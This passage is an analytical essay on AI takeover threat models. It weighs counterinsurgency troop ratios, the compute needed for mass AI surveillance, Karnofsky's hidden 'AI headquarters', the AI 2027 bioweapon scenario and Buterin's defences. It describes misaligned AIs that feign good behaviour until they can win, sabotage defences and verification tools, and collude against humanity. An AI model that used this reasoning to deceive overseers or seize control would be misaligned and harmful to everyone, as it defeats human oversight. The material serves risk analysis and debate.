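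The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using 171 campaigns since the First World War. Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant succeeded more often, but each increase helped less than the one before, and he found no threshold at 20 or any other number.

Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues studied 41 campaigns for the Pentagon in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (2010) and found a stronger effect. They estimated a 50% chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 residents and 75% with 40, which gives the old rule of 20 per 1,000 a chance of roughly 55%. By that estimate, an AI would need 320 million guards for a 75% chance of holding the whole world.

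Kneece and colleagues got a clearer result than other researchers partly because they measured troop numbers against the population of the area where the fighting took place rather than the whole country. They also counted a stalemate as a success for the government. That definition may suit an AI, which might need only to avoid losing. Their counts are a little inconsistent. They report four losses among the 25 campaigns with more than 20 troops per 1,000 people, but their breakdown of roughly the same group implies seven failures among 26.

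Other analysts estimate the troops needed from the number of insurgents instead of inhabitants. In a study of 83 cases by the Dupuy Institute, which researches military history, governments with more than ten soldiers per insurgent nearly always won. If one person in 500 took up arms worldwide, there would be 16 million insurgents, and the AI would again need 160 million soldiers. If one in 100 did, it would need 800 million. Quinlivan quotes Richard Clutterbuck, a veteran of Malaya, who called such ratios "a dangerous illusion" because the number of troops the British needed had so little to do with the number of guerrillas.

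### Why an AI might need fewer

All these figures are for human soldiers, who need sleep and time at home. Quinlivan calculated that if a fifth of an army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years between tours. Keeping 160 million soldiers abroad at that pace would take an army of 800 million. Machines don't need time at home, and one that worked around the clock might replace about five people working shifts. At that rate, the AI would need 32 million machines. If factories made the 500,000 humanoid robots a year that analysts forecast for 2030, building them would take 64 years, even if none broke. Armed drones are much cheaper and quicker to make, but they are poor at searching houses or guarding a food queue.

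Surveillance would reduce the number further, and an AI could do far more of it than any secret police. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, more than five for every 1,000 people, and many of them spent their days listening to recordings or reading private letters.

Transcribing and reading everything people say would probably take an AI less than 2% of the AI computing power that existed at the start of 2026. If everyone in the world says 16,000 words a day, about what a 2007 study of American students found, the transcripts would come to around 170 trillion tokens a day. A small model with 8 billion weights uses about 16 billion operations to read a token, so it would need 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day. An H100 chip doing 300 trillion operations a second does 2.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so about 100,000 chips could keep up. Turning the speech into text might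 double that number.

The weak point of this system would be its microphones, which would hear only people who kept a phone or another device near them. Fighters would soon stop doing so. The AI could look for people who had stopped carrying phones, but it would also find many who were merely frightened or couldn't charge them, so it would still have to send something to each address to check.

The evidence on brutality is less clear than the evidence on surveillance. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, a RAND study of 30 insurgencies, found that repression could win phases of a war but generally didn't bring lasting success. Quinlivan notes that the campaign in Punjab, notorious for disappearances and executions, still needed 115,000 men. Those governments wanted to keep ruling the people they punished, which limited how far they could go and gave survivors a reason to join the rebels. An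 AI that didn't want subjects wouldn't have that limit. If it killed half the population, it would need half as many guards under the rule of 20, and an AI with weapons of mass destruction could ignore the rule.

An AI might also ignore most people and hold only data centres, power plants, mines and factories. Guarding 10,000 such sites with 100 machines each would take a million machines, plus more for the roads and power lines between them. If each machine did the work of five soldiers, the same million could control about 250 million people under the rule of 20, or 3% of humanity. An AI with a force that size could not govern most of the world, but it might be very hard to dislodge from its own sites. People would then be besieging it instead of hiding from it.

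### Karnofsky's headquarters

Holden Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined starts with how many of them there could be. He sets aside why AIs would attack and assumes they are no more capable than skilled people working remotely. Drawing on Cotra's earlier estimates, he supposes that training such an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the AI could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to rent hardware for more copies.

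Karnofsky's scenario is set in the mid-2030s. Its training run is nearly 30,000 times as large as Llama 3.1's. All the AI chips that existed at the start of 2026 could probably run about 190,000 copies of a leading model. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it does require AI to become very common before people realise it is hostile.

He accepts that being software is a disadvantage for the AIs, because people could attack the places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need at least one secure site, which he calls an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and build weapons. Human allies might own the site on paper, or a company might believe that its server farm was still working for its customers. An AI that already operated military equipment might be able to defend some land openly. Once a headquarters had enough weapons, governments would hesitate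 to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Meanwhile, AIs elsewhere would keep behaving well until they saw a real chance of success, much as would-be revolutionaries avoid doomed uprisings.

A headquarters that relied on outside suppliers would resemble a besieged fort more than a small country. An unattended data centre would probably stop running within a year or so, and a blockade could keep out parts and fuel. Karnofsky's best answer is that nobody would know which site to blockade, since a headquarters that belonged to the AI's human allies would look like any other business. The argument therefore depends heavily on the AI's physical means, and on the site staying secret until the AI has them.

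At that early stage the AI is in the insurgents' position. It is weaker than its enemy, hides among ordinary customers, and needs sympathisers and a refuge. Modern insurgents who lost a state sponsor usually lost the war, so governments might do more good by agreeing in advance not to shelter a rogue AI than by preparing for a guerrilla war against one.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

The darker ending of *AI 2027* has no insurgency. In mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1, which controls most of the economy, infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

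In *My response to AI 2027*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario makes the AI's victory too easy. He says the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. In his view, if one AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to put better air filters in people's buildings.

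Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease to a quarter and that tests which warn people within hours could cut it to a third. Even a crude boost to the immune system might divide it by another 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an eighteenfold reduction, and his range is ten to twenty. He thinks that would stop even measles. A measles patient is usually said to infect 12–18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would just about stop it, but a tenfold cut would leave each patient infecting 1.2 to 1.8 others on average. The factors also multiply only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

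Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would be deterred from attacking if the attack were likely to fail even partly, though he doesn't expect people to win cleanly. Suppose complete control is worth 1 to the AI, defeat is worth 0, and staying quiet has an expected value of 0.9. The AI should then attack only if its chance of success is above 90%, so fairly modest defences might be enough to discourage it. But if people were destroying its data centres and the expected value of not attacking had fallen to 0.3, any chance above 30% would justify an attack. Buterin's kind of deterrence therefore works on an AI that is doing well, and an insurgency might weaken that deterrence.

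The defences can work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the world's local police and security forces, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants defences. Buterin is more hopeful than most security experts about preventing hacking. He expects that developers with AI tools will eventually find the bugs in critical software before releasing it. Against persuasion, he wants people to have AIs on their own devices that are loyal to them and can warn them of manipulation. He thinks these would help a lot even if only politicians and officials had them.

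How much the second-best AI could help depends on how quickly the leader pulls ahead. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, suppose each AI's growth is proportional to the square of its ability (d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²), and one AI starts 10% ahead of another. By the time the slower one is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the faster one is eleven times as capable as the slower one. With a lead that large, the second-best AI might not be much help.

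### What his critics answered

Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He conceded that history is usually messier than his scenario and that he could imagine "a messy war" in place of one decisive strike. He still thought people would lose. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people can't have loyal AIs on their phones, and the AIs that design the air filters are also planning the attack. The AI researcher Abram Demski similarly argued in the discussion that the AIs could fail to build a defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or build it badly.

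Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeovers, thought such sabotage might give the AI away. A company could ask its own experts for the 50 most promising defences, compare their list with the AI's, and get suspicious if the AI had missed something good. Kokotajlo replied by analogy that outsiders could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and he thought it quite plausible that OpenAI would be doing none of them. Some people would conclude that the company was sinister and others that it had different priorities, and nothing would happen. His analogy fits what happened on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw odd behaviour and found an innocent explanation for it. But Davidson was describing a company whose staff feared for their own lives, and Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if staff already distrusted their AI.

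Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a six-month lead would matter. Kokotajlo thought a well-behaved AI six months behind the leader would be too far behind to save anyone. Davidson pointed out that an AI would need years to build physical infrastructure, so six months might not matter much. Davidson's argument is more convincing if the AI has to build tens of millions of robots than if it needs only one laboratory.

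Another reply to Buterin argued that good defences might prevent a single blow that ended the war, but would not be enough to win it. Even with a power grid that nobody could hack, a country like France would still have to beat an army of robots made by the world's two largest economies. Buterin has a stronger case that defences could prevent the single blow, which would at least leave people alive to resist.

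Buterin's second-best AI would act as an insurgency's foreign sponsor, but it is unclear whose side it would take. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, expected several misaligned AIs to join forces against humanity and share the gains. A commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people. Three AIs that split the world equally would get a third each, while humanity might offer a single defector 80%. Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it, and that the AI would deliberately sabotage any tools it gave them for checking. Davidson thought humans might be the more credible partners, since they have courts and routinely use them, whereas an AI that broke the law to seize power would give the other AIs good reason to doubt its promises.

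Ruthenis is probably right about an AI that is vastly smarter than people and no longer needs them. As long as an AI still needs power-station crews, people can enforce a bargain by walking out.

### Would people unite?

A general attack on humanity would be bad for nearly everyone, unlike most civil wars, in which each side hopes to gain. It therefore seems natural to expect people to drop their quarrels once the threat was clear. The officials and analysts in RAND's crisis game wanted to work with China as soon as they believed a rogue AI was responsible. Winston Churchill, a lifelong enemy of communism, promised to help the Soviet Union on the day Germany invaded it in June 1941.

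The wider alliance took longer to form. Twenty-six governments signed the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942, 28 months after the invasion of Poland, and several joined only after being attacked. Each country also has a reason to let others do the fighting. An AI could encourage this by treating some countries well, as the Spaniards did with Tlaxcala. People would unite much more readily against an AI that wanted to kill everyone than against one that wanted taxes, provided they discovered its aim in time.

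Even if people united, they might still lose. In a scenario exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the players got every government to cooperate and disconnected the world's AI servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them look for it, and most of them agreed at the end that they had lost.

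### No time to resist

Some people think the question is moot because a capable AI wouldn't start a fight it could lose. Demski argues that a superintelligent AI's method would probably be better than any plan people could think of, so showing that one plan might fail proves little. This is a reasonable warning against feeling safe because of a defence such as air filters. But no particular defence could disprove the argument, since the AI might always have a better method, and the argument doesn't show how likely such a method is to exist. RAND's study of extinction, by contrast, tested specific routes one by one.

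A single decisive blow makes sense only for an AI that wants people dead or helpless, can run its own hardware afterwards, and can prepare weapons before anyone notices. If it wanted people's labour, it would have to leave them alive, and they could then resist for a long time.

People might also not resist because they saw nothing to resist. By the time Consensus-1 attacks in *AI 2027*, the company that built it and the American government have trusted it for years, and it has done a lot of good. People who handed over their power stations, armies and factories by contract, one at a time, might never be able to name the date they lost control, as conquered peoples usually could when their capital fell.

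The AI agents of 2026 were far less patient than this. The ones that attacked Hugging Face and Epoch AI were conspicuous, and a rogue AI that behaved like them would give people plenty of warning. But incident reports cover only AIs that were caught, so they are very weak evidence about whether a more patient one exists.
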